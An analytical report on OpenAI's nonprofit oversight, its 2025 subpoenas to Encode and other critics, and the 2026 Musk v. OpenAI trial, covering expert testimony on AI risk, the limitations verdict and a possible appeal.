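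In August, OpenAI paused some training and testing of its Astra model because it might have reached a critical level of cyber capability. The September update attributes the pause to the company's own security requirements and doesn't mention an order from the committee. The pause is therefore weak evidence that the nonprofit used its power, though executives may have acted partly because they expected the committee to insist. The update appeared before OpenAI paused more training in late September and shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, so it can't show whether the committee had any part in those decisions.

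The update, by staff of Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions. The attack is a good reason to ask whether OpenAI broke the rule, but it doesn't prove a breach. Employees can misjudge a danger without thinking about shareholders, and the rule governs what directors consider, so proving a violation would require evidence of what the directors knew and why they acted.

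The evidence on resources is more troubling. The researchers found no public sign that the nonprofit had any staff to help it oversee the PBC, although it had hired people to make grants. The committee's members are part-time directors. At the trial Taylor described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to deny the committee's role. The description is still odd, because he chairs the nonprofit and it can stop a release.

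By early September, OpenAI had not named the second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board, which it must do by late October 2026. The two directors it appointed in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards, and both run companies that are OpenAI customers. The PBC's first annual report on its mission is also due around late October. The researchers want OpenAI to explain in the report what the committee knew before the Hugging Face attack and when it has delayed or stopped a model.

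## OpenAI's subpoenas to Encode and other critics

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI's lawyers began subpoenaing documents from nonprofits that had opposed its restructuring. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind them. The nonprofits called this a pretext for intimidation, because OpenAI also demanded the names of all their donors and, in some cases, their files on state AI bills.

### Who received them

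*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) dates the first known pair of subpoenas to early August, one addressed to Encode and the other to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, personally. A sheriff's deputy brought Calvin's to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. On August 19, a process server knocked at the Oklahoma home of Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. Johnston was away and received two 15-page subpoenas by email.

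By October 20, at least seven nonprofits had said publicly that OpenAI had subpoenaed them, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025).

| Recipient | Date served | Reported requests beyond ties to Musk or Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Encode and Calvin | Early August | All funders, OpenAI's governance, the California bill SB 53 |
| Midas Project and Johnston | August 19 | All funders, OpenAI's governance, investment in OpenAI |
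| Future of Life Institute (FLI) and its president, Max Tegmark | Tegmark in August, FLI on October 2 | "Quite broad", according to FLI |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | Not reported | All funders, OpenAI's governance, the California bills SB 1047 and AB 501 |
| Ekō, a campaign group | Not reported | All funders, OpenAI's governance |
| San Francisco Foundation | Not reported | OpenAI's structure and governance |
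| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity | Not reported | Not reported |

### The nine requests to Encode

After Calvin described his subpoena on X in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, published the list of documents it demanded. The blogger thezvi transcribed the list in *OpenAI #15*.

| No. | Subject | Limited to Musk, Meta or groups linked to them? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How Encode was founded | Yes |
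| 2 | Coordination on Encode's advocacy about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Yes |
| 3 | Communications about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Yes |
| 4 | Gifts, grants, loans or investments | Yes |
| 5 | All of Encode's funders, with amounts and dates | No |
| 6 | OpenAI's governance and any change to it | No |
| 7 | SB 53 and its potential impact on OpenAI | No |
| 8 | An open letter to OpenAI about the restructuring | Yes |
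| 9 | Musk's $97.4 billion bid, or any other bid for OpenAI | No |

Requests 2 and 3 also named FLI, to which Musk had given $10 million in 2015 for research on AI safety.

SB 53, which Encode had worked on, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. The bill was still before the legislature when OpenAI served its subpoena on Encode, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it at the end of September 2025. Request no. 7 asked for everything Encode had written about the bill, including anything that showed Musk's involvement. According to Calvin, this covered his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

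### The rules for a subpoena to a non-party

Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a party's lawyer issue a subpoena without a judge's approval, though a judge can hold a recipient in contempt for ignoring it. The documents it requests must be relevant to a claim or defense, and the effort of finding them must be proportionate to what the case needs. The lawyer must also take reasonable steps to spare the recipient undue burden or expense.

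The least expensive way for a recipient to resist a subpoena is to send a written objection, normally within 14 days. The recipient then doesn't have to hand anything over unless a judge orders it, and the party that wants the documents has to request that order from the federal court where the recipient would have to comply. A dispute with the Midas Project could therefore have started in Oklahoma.

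The recipient can also go to court first and ask a judge to quash the subpoena. *Benjamin Mann motion to quash deposition subpoena* (2025), from a different case about OpenAI, makes the usual arguments that Mann was not a party and knew nothing unique, that the plaintiffs had not tried to get the same information from OpenAI, and that the subpoena would burden him unduly.

Advocacy groups have a further defense under the First Amendment. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), the Ninth Circuit ruled that a ballot campaign didn't have to give its internal strategy messages to its opponents in a lawsuit. If disclosure would probably discourage people from working together politically, the party that wants the messages must show that they are highly relevant, that its request is carefully tailored, and that it can't get the information elsewhere. Encode's internal discussions of SB 53 closely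 resemble the messages in *Perry*. Its emails to legislators are less clearly protected, because the court limited its ruling to private, internal communications.

### OpenAI's reason and Encode's denial

Kwon wrote that Encode was one of the first outside groups to file in support of Musk and had not fully disclosed its funding. He thought a safety group siding with Musk "raises legitimate questions about what is going on." OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest.

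OpenAI had a legal basis for asking about Musk. In its April 9, 2025 counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) accused him of "continued attacks" that culminated in a "fake takeover bid", and asked the court to stop him. If Musk had secretly paid nonprofits to campaign against the company, those payments would plausibly have been part of the same conduct. Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and then collaborated on the *Not For Private Gain* letter, conceded that the counterclaims entitled OpenAI to relevant information from third parties if its requests were well founded and narrow. But James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field it was "really hard" to see how Musk's funding of nonprofits would be relevant to the lawsuit, given how speculative the links were.

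Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode, had nothing to do with SB 53 and had never spoken to the group. Encode's lawyers had also certified in its brief that only Encode and its counsel had paid for the brief. Page argued that OpenAI could therefore find out who was funding Encode's part in the case just by reading it. Page was right about the brief, but the certification didn't cover Encode's salaries or rent, which a donor could pay without funding any particular filing. It was reasonable for Kwon to notice this. Request no. 4 would have shown whether Musk was funding Encode without making the group name every other donor.

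His main reason for suspicion was weak, however, because a safety group didn't need Musk's money to oppose the restructuring. Encode had objected on safety grounds that many in the field shared, and had supported only one of Musk's four injunction requests. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher, pointed out that most of the AI safety community was skeptical of OpenAI's move to a for-profit.

The explanation fits the other recipients less well. According to Page, none of the Midas Project, Ekō and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had filed a brief in the case. Kwon replied that several groups, "some of them suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project", had campaigned against the restructuring, which raised the same question about funding. Johnston noted that his group's public tax filing showed income of less than $75,000 the previous year. "If Musk were funding us, he'd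 have to be very thrifty about it," he told Field. The San Francisco Foundation said it had told OpenAI's representatives months before the subpoena that it had no relationship with Musk.

### The charge of intimidation

Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to frighten its critics while the legislature was debating SB 53. Johnston suspected that OpenAI wanted either to learn whom its opponents had been talking to or to overload them with paperwork in the weeks before the attorneys general of California and Delaware decided on the restructuring.

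The timing also has an innocent explanation. On July 9, about a month before OpenAI served Encode, the court allowed OpenAI to seek evidence about Musk's bid in the first phase of the case. OpenAI had already subpoenaed Meta in June. Its lawyers might well have subpoenaed the nonprofits in August even without the bill.

The wording of request no. 7, which covered "all" documents about SB 53, is harder to explain. Kwon said that asking for "all" documents is standard because lawyers expect to negotiate a request down, and that critics were fixating on one word. But OpenAI's lawyers limited request no. 8, about the open letter, to involvement by Musk and his associates, and they could have limited request no. 7 in the same way. Kwon's explanation also depends on the lawyers having negotiated afterward. He said that the lawyers on both sides had civil exchanges, while Calvin said that OpenAI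 never replied to Encode's written objection.

None of this proves that OpenAI's leaders wanted to scare anyone. Timothy Lee, a journalist who had covered such cases for twenty years, said he had never heard of a company behaving like this, but he thought OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and supervised them badly. Richard Ngo, one of the twelve former employees whose brief the judge had refused, called Lee's phrase "scorched-earth" extremely hyperbolic. Musk's side also pursued outsiders hard. *Musk Accuses OpenAI Ex-Exec Of Subpoena 'Cat And Mouse'* (Eslinger, 2025) reports that Musk's agents tried eleven times to serve a former interim chief executive of OpenAI before a magistrate judge let them use FedEx. Having run the company, though, she was an obvious witness, unlike a group that had lobbied for a state bill.

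Lee's explanation also became harder to accept after Kwon publicly defended the subpoenas and called them routine. OpenAI could have blamed its lawyers and apologized instead.

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, criticized the subpoenas on X in a personal capacity, writing that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so. He agreed that Musk was "out to get us", but thought OpenAI had plenty of public material to fight him with and plenty of constructive ways to engage on SB 53. He compared the episode to the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements. He wrote that OpenAI had corrected that mistake and should have learned that it would lose people's trust if it even seemed to be targeting "the little guy". His objection is good evidence that some people at OpenAI found the subpoenas excessive, though he didn't claim to know why the company had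 sent them.

### The magistrate judge's comment and the results

In August, a judge said the court was reconsidering the evidence-gathering it had allowed on Musk's bid after seeing how much OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening", according to Field. The comment probably comes from the magistrate judge's late-August ruling that postponed questions about the bid and Meta's part in it.

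Calvin said the magistrate judge had "chastised" OpenAI. That is roughly fair, but the judge criticized how OpenAI had conducted discovery in general, and the ruling that Koenig reported was about the bid and Meta. The ruling still weakened OpenAI's position against the nonprofits, since request no. 9 was about the bid and other requests depended on a connection with Musk or Meta. OpenAI nevertheless served FLI more than a month later.

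Neither Calvin nor Kwon mentioned a ruling on Encode's own objection. Encode refused to produce any documents, and Calvin told Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, that OpenAI had said nothing since. Kwon wrote that Encode's side had denied having some of the material and refused to answer about the rest. "Discovery is now closed, and that's that," he wrote, adding that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered. OpenAI apparently let the matter drop, which can support either side, because it might have asked in good faith and accepted the denial, or mainly wanted to burden Encode and had no need for the documents.

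No public evidence shows that Musk funded or directed Encode. Musk himself disclosed that he had approached Mark Zuckerberg about helping finance his bid for OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Tried to Enlist Zuckerberg to Help Finance OpenAI Bid* (2025). OpenAI continued to pursue its wider theory in April 2026, when Kwon asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk in his efforts to block the restructuring, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

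### What it cost to oppose OpenAI

The Midas Project had the best-documented loss. After the subpoena, Johnston applied for legal insurance, and every insurer he approached turned him down. At least one explicitly cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk.

Encode's lawyers worked for free, which Calvin estimated had saved the group thousands or tens of thousands of dollars in legal fees. He called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life. Encode had three full-time employees at the time.

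Grimmelmann predicted that searching the groups' records, or fighting the subpoenas in court, would be expensive. The cost of a search depends heavily on the breadth of the request. Suppose a small group has 12,000 messages that mention OpenAI's structure, and its lawyer charges $400 an hour and can check 50 messages an hour. The review would take 240 hours and cost $96,000, more than the Midas Project's income for a year. If OpenAI had asked only for messages to and from Musk and there were none, the lawyer could have finished in an afternoon. No recipient is known to have paid a bill like the hypothetical $96,000 one, partly because a written objection can postpone the search indefinitely.

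The most serious fear was that the subpoenas would discourage sources from speaking. The Midas Project had drawn on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees for *The OpenAI Files*, its report on the company, and full compliance would have given OpenAI its records of those conversations. An employee who knows about a skipped safety test may hesitate to tell a watchdog if the company can later demand the watchdog's notes. By October, Johnston had avoided handing over everything OpenAI wanted, and no source is known to have been exposed. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in January 2026 that the subpoenas were among the reasons nonprofit and foundation leaders were uneasy about OpenAI. That does not show that anyone had stopped speaking.

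The groups that went public continued to speak out. Calvin spoke to the San Francisco Standard about his subpoena in September, before Newsom signed SB 53. He told Goldman he had held back the details until then to keep attention on the bill. Staff of Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology were still publishing criticism of OpenAI a year later.

The parties to a case can subpoena a group that files an amicus brief, though the group can't demand documents from them. Kwon cited Encode's brief as his reason for subpoenaing Encode. OpenAI also subpoenaed groups that had only campaigned, so staying out of the case would not have guaranteed safety. It is hard to find out how many other groups the subpoenas deterred, because a group that read about them and decided not to file a brief had no reason to announce it.

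## The safety argument at the 2026 trial and on appeal

When Musk's case went to trial in Oakland on April 27, 2026, his lawyers called two earlier critics of OpenAI's restructuring as witnesses. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, had supported Encode's brief and signed the *Not For Private Gain* letter. Rosemary Campbell was one of the twelve former employees whose brief Gonzalez Rogers had refused. The judge let jurors hear that AI carries serious risks and that companies have strong reasons to race toward AGI, but she barred Russell from discussing catastrophe or human extinction. On May 18, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never decided whether OpenAI had broken a charitable promise.

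### Why the judge allowed any evidence on AI risk

Fortune (2026) reported that the judge let Musk drop his fraud claims just before jury selection, which left two claims for trial, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Unjust enrichment is a claim that someone has gained unfairly at another's expense and should give up the gain. Musk also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach of trust.

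Musk had to show that OpenAI took his gifts for a charitable purpose and then used them for something else. Neither claim required him to prove that AI is dangerous, so OpenAI tried to keep Russell from testifying. At a hearing on March 13, its lawyers accepted Russell's academic credentials but argued that his opinions lacked scientific authority and were only his personal views, according to Local News Matters.

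Gonzalez Rogers, of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, mostly disagreed. In her second pretrial order, issued on March 25, she listed Russell's four opinions and ruled on each.

| Russell's opinion | Ruling |
|---|---|
| AI is a powerful and transformative technology | Allowed |
| Without more work on understanding and controlling AI, it presents substantial risks of misuse, systemic effects and malfunction | Allowed |
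| Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue AGI despite the safety risks | Allowed |
| If the risks are not adequately addressed, they could become catastrophic | Excluded |

Russell had no opinion on OpenAI's safety practices, but the judge thought his general testimony could still help jurors decide whether the company had breached its charitable commitments by pursuing profit. She did not explain how. Presumably, the more dangerous AI looked in 2015, the more reason a donor had to insist that a charity develop it, and the more it mattered if the charity later put profit first.

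In the dispute over the fourth opinion, OpenAI's lawyer told the judge that Russell put the risk of an existential disaster at 1 to 3 percent a year for ten years, which would add up to between 10 and 26 percent over the decade. The lawyer feared that such figures would make jurors worry about themselves and their families. Musk's side answered that Russell had cited industry leaders' estimates only to show that a risk existed, and confirmed that he did not adopt the figures as his own. The judge excluded the opinion because an expert may not simply pass on what other people have said, and because the unsupported probabilities were likely to prejudice the jury.

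Her concern about the numbers was reasonable. Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI can't be checked against past cases, so OpenAI could not have tested them properly on cross-examination. But she excluded the whole opinion, including the part that had led Russell to support Encode, which didn't depend on any number.

### The argument over a slide

On April 30, before the jury came in, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo proposed to show jurors a slide that mentioned the risk of catastrophe. He argued that the judge had barred only numerical estimates, not every reference to the risk, Piedmont Exedra reported. His argument was fair, since her reasoning dealt almost entirely with probabilities, but her ruling barred the whole fourth opinion. She sided with OpenAI and told him that Russell could not discuss a catastrophic or extinction event at all.

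"This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said, as quoted in ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). She did not deny that there were risks, and NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports her saying that a federal court might one day hold a trial on them.

Molo said it was ironic that OpenAI presented itself as concerned with safety while trying to stop the jury from hearing about extinction. The judge replied that it was also ironic that Musk was building a company in the same field. She added that plenty of people probably did not want to put humanity's future in his hands either.

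This exchange shows how much the choice of plaintiff weakened the safety argument. Encode had no AI company, so nobody could have answered its lawyers this way. At the trial, the argument came from Musk, whose motives OpenAI was entitled to attack. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported that the company repeated its claim that he had been fine with a for-profit he could control. Altman later testified that Musk had wanted control to pass to his children after his death, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). If that is true, Musk's plan for AGI was about as far from charitable control as any company's.

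Although the judge did not let the scientist who could explain and defend the claim that AI could cause human extinction present it, jurors had already heard it from Musk, a competitor of OpenAI. Describing why he wanted a charitable AI laboratory, Musk said that AI could cure diseases and make everyone wealthy, "but it could also kill everyone."

### Other evidence the jury did not hear

The second pretrial order also excluded most evidence about the attorneys general. OpenAI's witnesses could say that the company had negotiated with California and Delaware over the restructuring, but they could not give details of the talks or say what the two states had decided. Musk had asked for this limit because jurors might have taken the states' decision not to object as proof that OpenAI had done nothing wrong. The judge noted that the evidence would have been one-sided because nobody from either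 office would testify. She also cited a clause in California's agreement under which the agreement has no effect on any other case.

The order made it harder for the jury to assess nonprofit control. Zico Kolter could tell jurors about the delays that the nonprofit's safety committee had requested, but OpenAI's witnesses could not explain what the states had required of the committee. The October 2025 terms were the most detailed attempt so far to make nonprofit control enforceable on safety matters.

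The judge also excluded as hearsay a series of social media posts from May 2024, offered by Musk, in which a former OpenAI executive had explained why he was leaving. Musk said he wanted them for a different purpose, to show that he had no reason to discover OpenAI's commercial turn any earlier. She rejected this because he had already said that he concluded in 2023 that OpenAI had turned commercial, and hired lawyers that year to investigate. She did allow testimony in which Helen Toner, a former director, answered questions about an article on AI regulation that she and another former director, Tasha McCauley, had written, since the words were Toner's own.

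### Russell on the race

Russell testified on May 4, listing dangers that included discrimination, unemployment, disinformation and emotional attachment to chatbots. He called making AI safe "an unsolved scientific problem", according to Local News Matters, and said that until researchers solve it, "each company feels that it needs to be in this race". The first company to reach AGI could gain a lasting lead, and a few companies might come to control most of the world's economic activity. With so much money at stake, he said, safety might become "a secondary consideration".

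In December 2024 he had claimed more specifically that the nonprofit's board was giving up its ability to stop OpenAI from exposing humanity to existential risk. At the trial he could not mention existential risk, and he does not discuss the board's powers in any of the three accounts of his testimony. So in those accounts he gave jurors a reason to want some check on AI companies but did not argue that a charity could provide it.

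Russell's account of the race only partly fits that argument. He blamed financial incentives, which supports the former employees' prediction that investors would push OpenAI to cut corners. But he also described pressure from competitors, which a charity would feel too if it wanted its company to stay ahead. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026) compares his testimony to a December 2025 report by RAND, a policy research organization. The report modeled the pursuit of AGI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each competitor does better by continuing, whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if they all stopped. RAND proposed that the competitors coordinate.

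On Russell's account of the incentives, nonprofit control of one AI company is useful but far from enough. Suppose three companies are racing to build AGI and a charity controls one of them. Because the charity cares about the public's safety, it may be willing to slow down when the other two are not. If it does, the other two keep racing, and the most careful company has less influence over how AGI arrives. The charity helps most if its example or assistance changes what the others do, which was the idea behind the stop-and-assist clause in OpenAI's Charter.

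On cross-examination, a lawyer used this point against Musk, telling Russell that Tesla was trying to develop AGI and asking whether the same incentives would apply to its chief executive. Russell said he did not know whether Tesla was doing so, but if it was, "then, yes." The answer was consistent with the rest of his testimony, but it made his evidence less useful to Musk, who was suing one company over a problem that Russell attributed to all of them. eWeek similarly concluded that Russell had made the race sound dangerous but had not shown that OpenAI broke a particular commitment.

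### Campbell and the experience of the board

Campbell testified on May 7 about her time at OpenAI. Its mission to benefit humanity had drawn her to the company, and in 2024 she worked on its AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and was especially concerned about a few companies gaining too much power. She said that OpenAI shifted its focus from research toward products during her years there. At the end of 2024 the company told her that it would dissolve her team. The staff could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, so she left. Piedmont Exedra quotes her as saying that it would be "difficult to achieve the mission without that kind of work being done".

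As a witness, Campbell could give the kind of facts that the judge had refused to take from a brief. But her testimony seems to have differed in focus from the former employees' brief, which was mostly about what executives had promised about nonprofit governance and what might happen without it. The report of her testimony is mainly about what happened to safety work while the nonprofit was in control.

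Her testimony therefore helped Musk more than it supported the brief's prediction. If OpenAI closed its safety teams under a board that owed its duty to humanity, Musk could argue that the company had already abandoned its mission. Anyone who wanted to keep the nonprofit in charge had to explain why it had allowed the closures. Campbell offered part of an explanation. Two independent directors resigned after Altman's return in November 2023, and she was concerned that the new directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience". On this view, the nonprofit kept its powers, but its new directors were less able to recognize when to use them.

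On cross-examination, a lawyer asked Campbell whether she understood how much computing power AI development required. She agreed that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Encode had read the Charter in much the same way. Her answer is right about the wording of the mission but less convincing as a plan for safety research, because studying the most capable models requires access to them, and somebody has to pay to build them.

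McCauley, who had voted to fire Altman, gave the most direct account of what it was like to exercise nonprofit control. In a recorded deposition, she said she had joined the board in 2018 believing that OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors". The structure worked only if executives kept the directors informed, and she said the board came to have "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Todor Markov had made a similar charge against Altman in his declaration, but McCauley had needed to rely on Altman's word to supervise the company. She was also increasingly unsure whether the board was meaningfully overseeing the for-profit while the stakes for safety were rising.

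David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who had no known part in the earlier briefs or letters, came closer than any other witness to Encode's legal argument. He testified for Musk about how charities are normally run. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released a GPT-4 Turbo model without a safety review and had falsely told others that no review was required. Schizer said that a charity's board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, because the safety of AI was a core part of OpenAI's mission. Encode had needed that link between safety and the mission, which the certificates of incorporation do not make. But Schizer was giving an opinion on facts that Musk had yet to prove, and he was a governance expert who did not claim to know AI.

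A lawyer for Microsoft responded that the nonprofit's stake in the business was then worth about $200 billion, and asked whether a lack of money kept it from pursuing any part of its mission. Schizer replied that the nonprofit could have had more. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had told jurors that the stake made the nonprofit one of the best-resourced charities in the world. All three treated the mission as something the charity could buy with enough money, as Meta and Bret Taylor had in 2024. Encode's objection that no payment could replace control was weaker by May 2026, because the nonprofit had kept the power to appoint the company's directors.

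Brockman also confirmed that his stake was worth close to $30 billion and that he had paid nothing for it. The former employees had argued that shareholders would find it hard to give up a race for the sake of safety. Brockman's stake shows how large a personal financial interest can be, even for an executive who owes duties to a charity, but it isn't evidence that he ever made a model less safe.

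### The verdict of May 18

The verdict form had eight questions and began with whether Musk had sued in time, according to MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict* (2026). Under the statute of limitations, the deadline for these claims depended on when Musk learned, or should have learned, of the alleged wrong. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the resulting cutoff dates.

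| Claim | Time limit | When Musk sued | Too late if he knew before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | 3 years | August 2024 | August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | 2 years | August 2024 | August 2022 |
| Microsoft's aiding of the breach | 3 years | November 2024 | November 2021 |

Musk told jurors that he understood the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023. Microsoft's lawyer confronted him with his Twitter post of September 24, 2020, written after OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive license to its GPT-3 model: "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft." Musk said he had meant it, but that Altman had then reassured him. Only the jurors know how much the post influenced them, but Musk wrote it well before all three cutoff dates.

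The nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, so the judge could have ruled differently, but she adopted it at once and dismissed his claims (Associated Press, 2026). "I think there's a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding," she said (Michigan Public, 2026).

A finding that a lawsuit was filed too late does not resolve the underlying dispute. Suppose a donor gives money to a library on the understanding that it will always be free. The library starts charging readers in 2019, the donor complains in a letter in 2020, and he sues in 2024. If he had three years to sue, a judge will dismiss the case without deciding whether the library made a binding promise or whether free libraries serve readers better.

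The jury in Musk's case likewise did not decide whether his gifts had created a charitable trust, a question the judge had called a toss-up in March 2025. In January 2026 she had found enough evidence to send the case to trial, citing Brockman's journal, in which he worried that Musk could correctly accuse the others of dishonesty about their plans. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that jurors also did not decide the question of Microsoft's involvement or OpenAI's argument that Musk's own conduct should defeat his claims.

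Each side claimed more than the jury had decided. Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly enriched themselves by "stealing a charity" and that the only question was when, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. He was right that the jury had not ruled on the merits, so it had not found any theft either. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, said the finding confirmed that the lawsuit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", but the jury had decided when Musk knew enough to sue, not why he sued.

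Even a victory for Musk would not have settled Encode's question. Jurors could have found that OpenAI broke a promise to remain a charity while believing that the promise made nobody safer. Safety might have become relevant when the judge considered remedies. Musk wanted her to remove Altman from the board and undo the 2025 restructuring, and a federal judge must consider the public interest before granting an injunction, whether preliminary or permanent. Encode or the researchers could then have asked to be heard on whether those remedies would protect the public. The verdict ended the case before that stage.

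The deadlines that barred Musk's claims also do not apply to California's attorney general, who has ten years to enforce a charitable trust under section 12596 of the state's Government Code. Rob Bonta is unlikely to sue over a restructuring that he agreed to allow, but he might sue over a later breach of the charity's purpose.

### Musk's planned appeal

Musk announced on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, arguing that the outcome set "a precedent to loot charities". The ruling sets no such precedent, because a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts and this one was about whether Musk had sued too late. An appeal could produce a binding decision, but it would probably also be about filing deadlines.

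News searches on December 4, 2026, found no confirmed notice of appeal, no post-trial ruling and no amicus brief. The searches did not cover either court's docket, so an unreported filing is possible. Some coverage mentions an xAI appeal that has already reached the Ninth Circuit, but that appeal is from a separate lawsuit in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centers.

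Musk may also have to wait to appeal, because his antitrust claims were still in mediation that summer. A losing party can usually appeal only after the trial court has resolved every claim, unless the judge enters a separate final judgment on some of them. An exception for orders that refuse an injunction might let him appeal sooner, since he had asked for one.

Musk would probably have a hard time on appeal. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge saw the timing as a factual issue, and appeals courts accept a trial judge's factual findings unless they are clearly wrong. The advisory jury gives Musk a possible argument, because a judge who uses one must still make her own findings. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Bloomberg Law (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026) that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court.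 But if the Ninth Circuit found Gonzalez Rogers's explanation too brief, it could simply ask her for fuller findings.

A legal argument about the deadline for suing would interest the outsiders more, because they had opposed the restructuring that OpenAI announced in December 2024, years after every cutoff date. Musk could argue that each step away from the charity was a new breach with its own deadline, so knowing about Microsoft's license in 2020 did not oblige him to sue over a plan that did not yet exist. OpenAI could answer that the later steps only continued a change he had known about and tolerated. The Ninth Circuit would decide the legal part of that dispute without deferring to the trial judge.

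Appeals courts, unlike trial courts, have a formal rule for amicus briefs. A state can file one without permission, while a private group needs consent from the parties or permission from the court. A brief supporting Musk would normally be due seven days after his own opening brief, so the absence of one by early December is weak evidence that Encode or the researchers have lost interest. Charity law specialists could help the court decide how deadlines for suing should work when a charity changes gradually. The dangers of AGI would matter even less to that question than they did to the one the jury decided.
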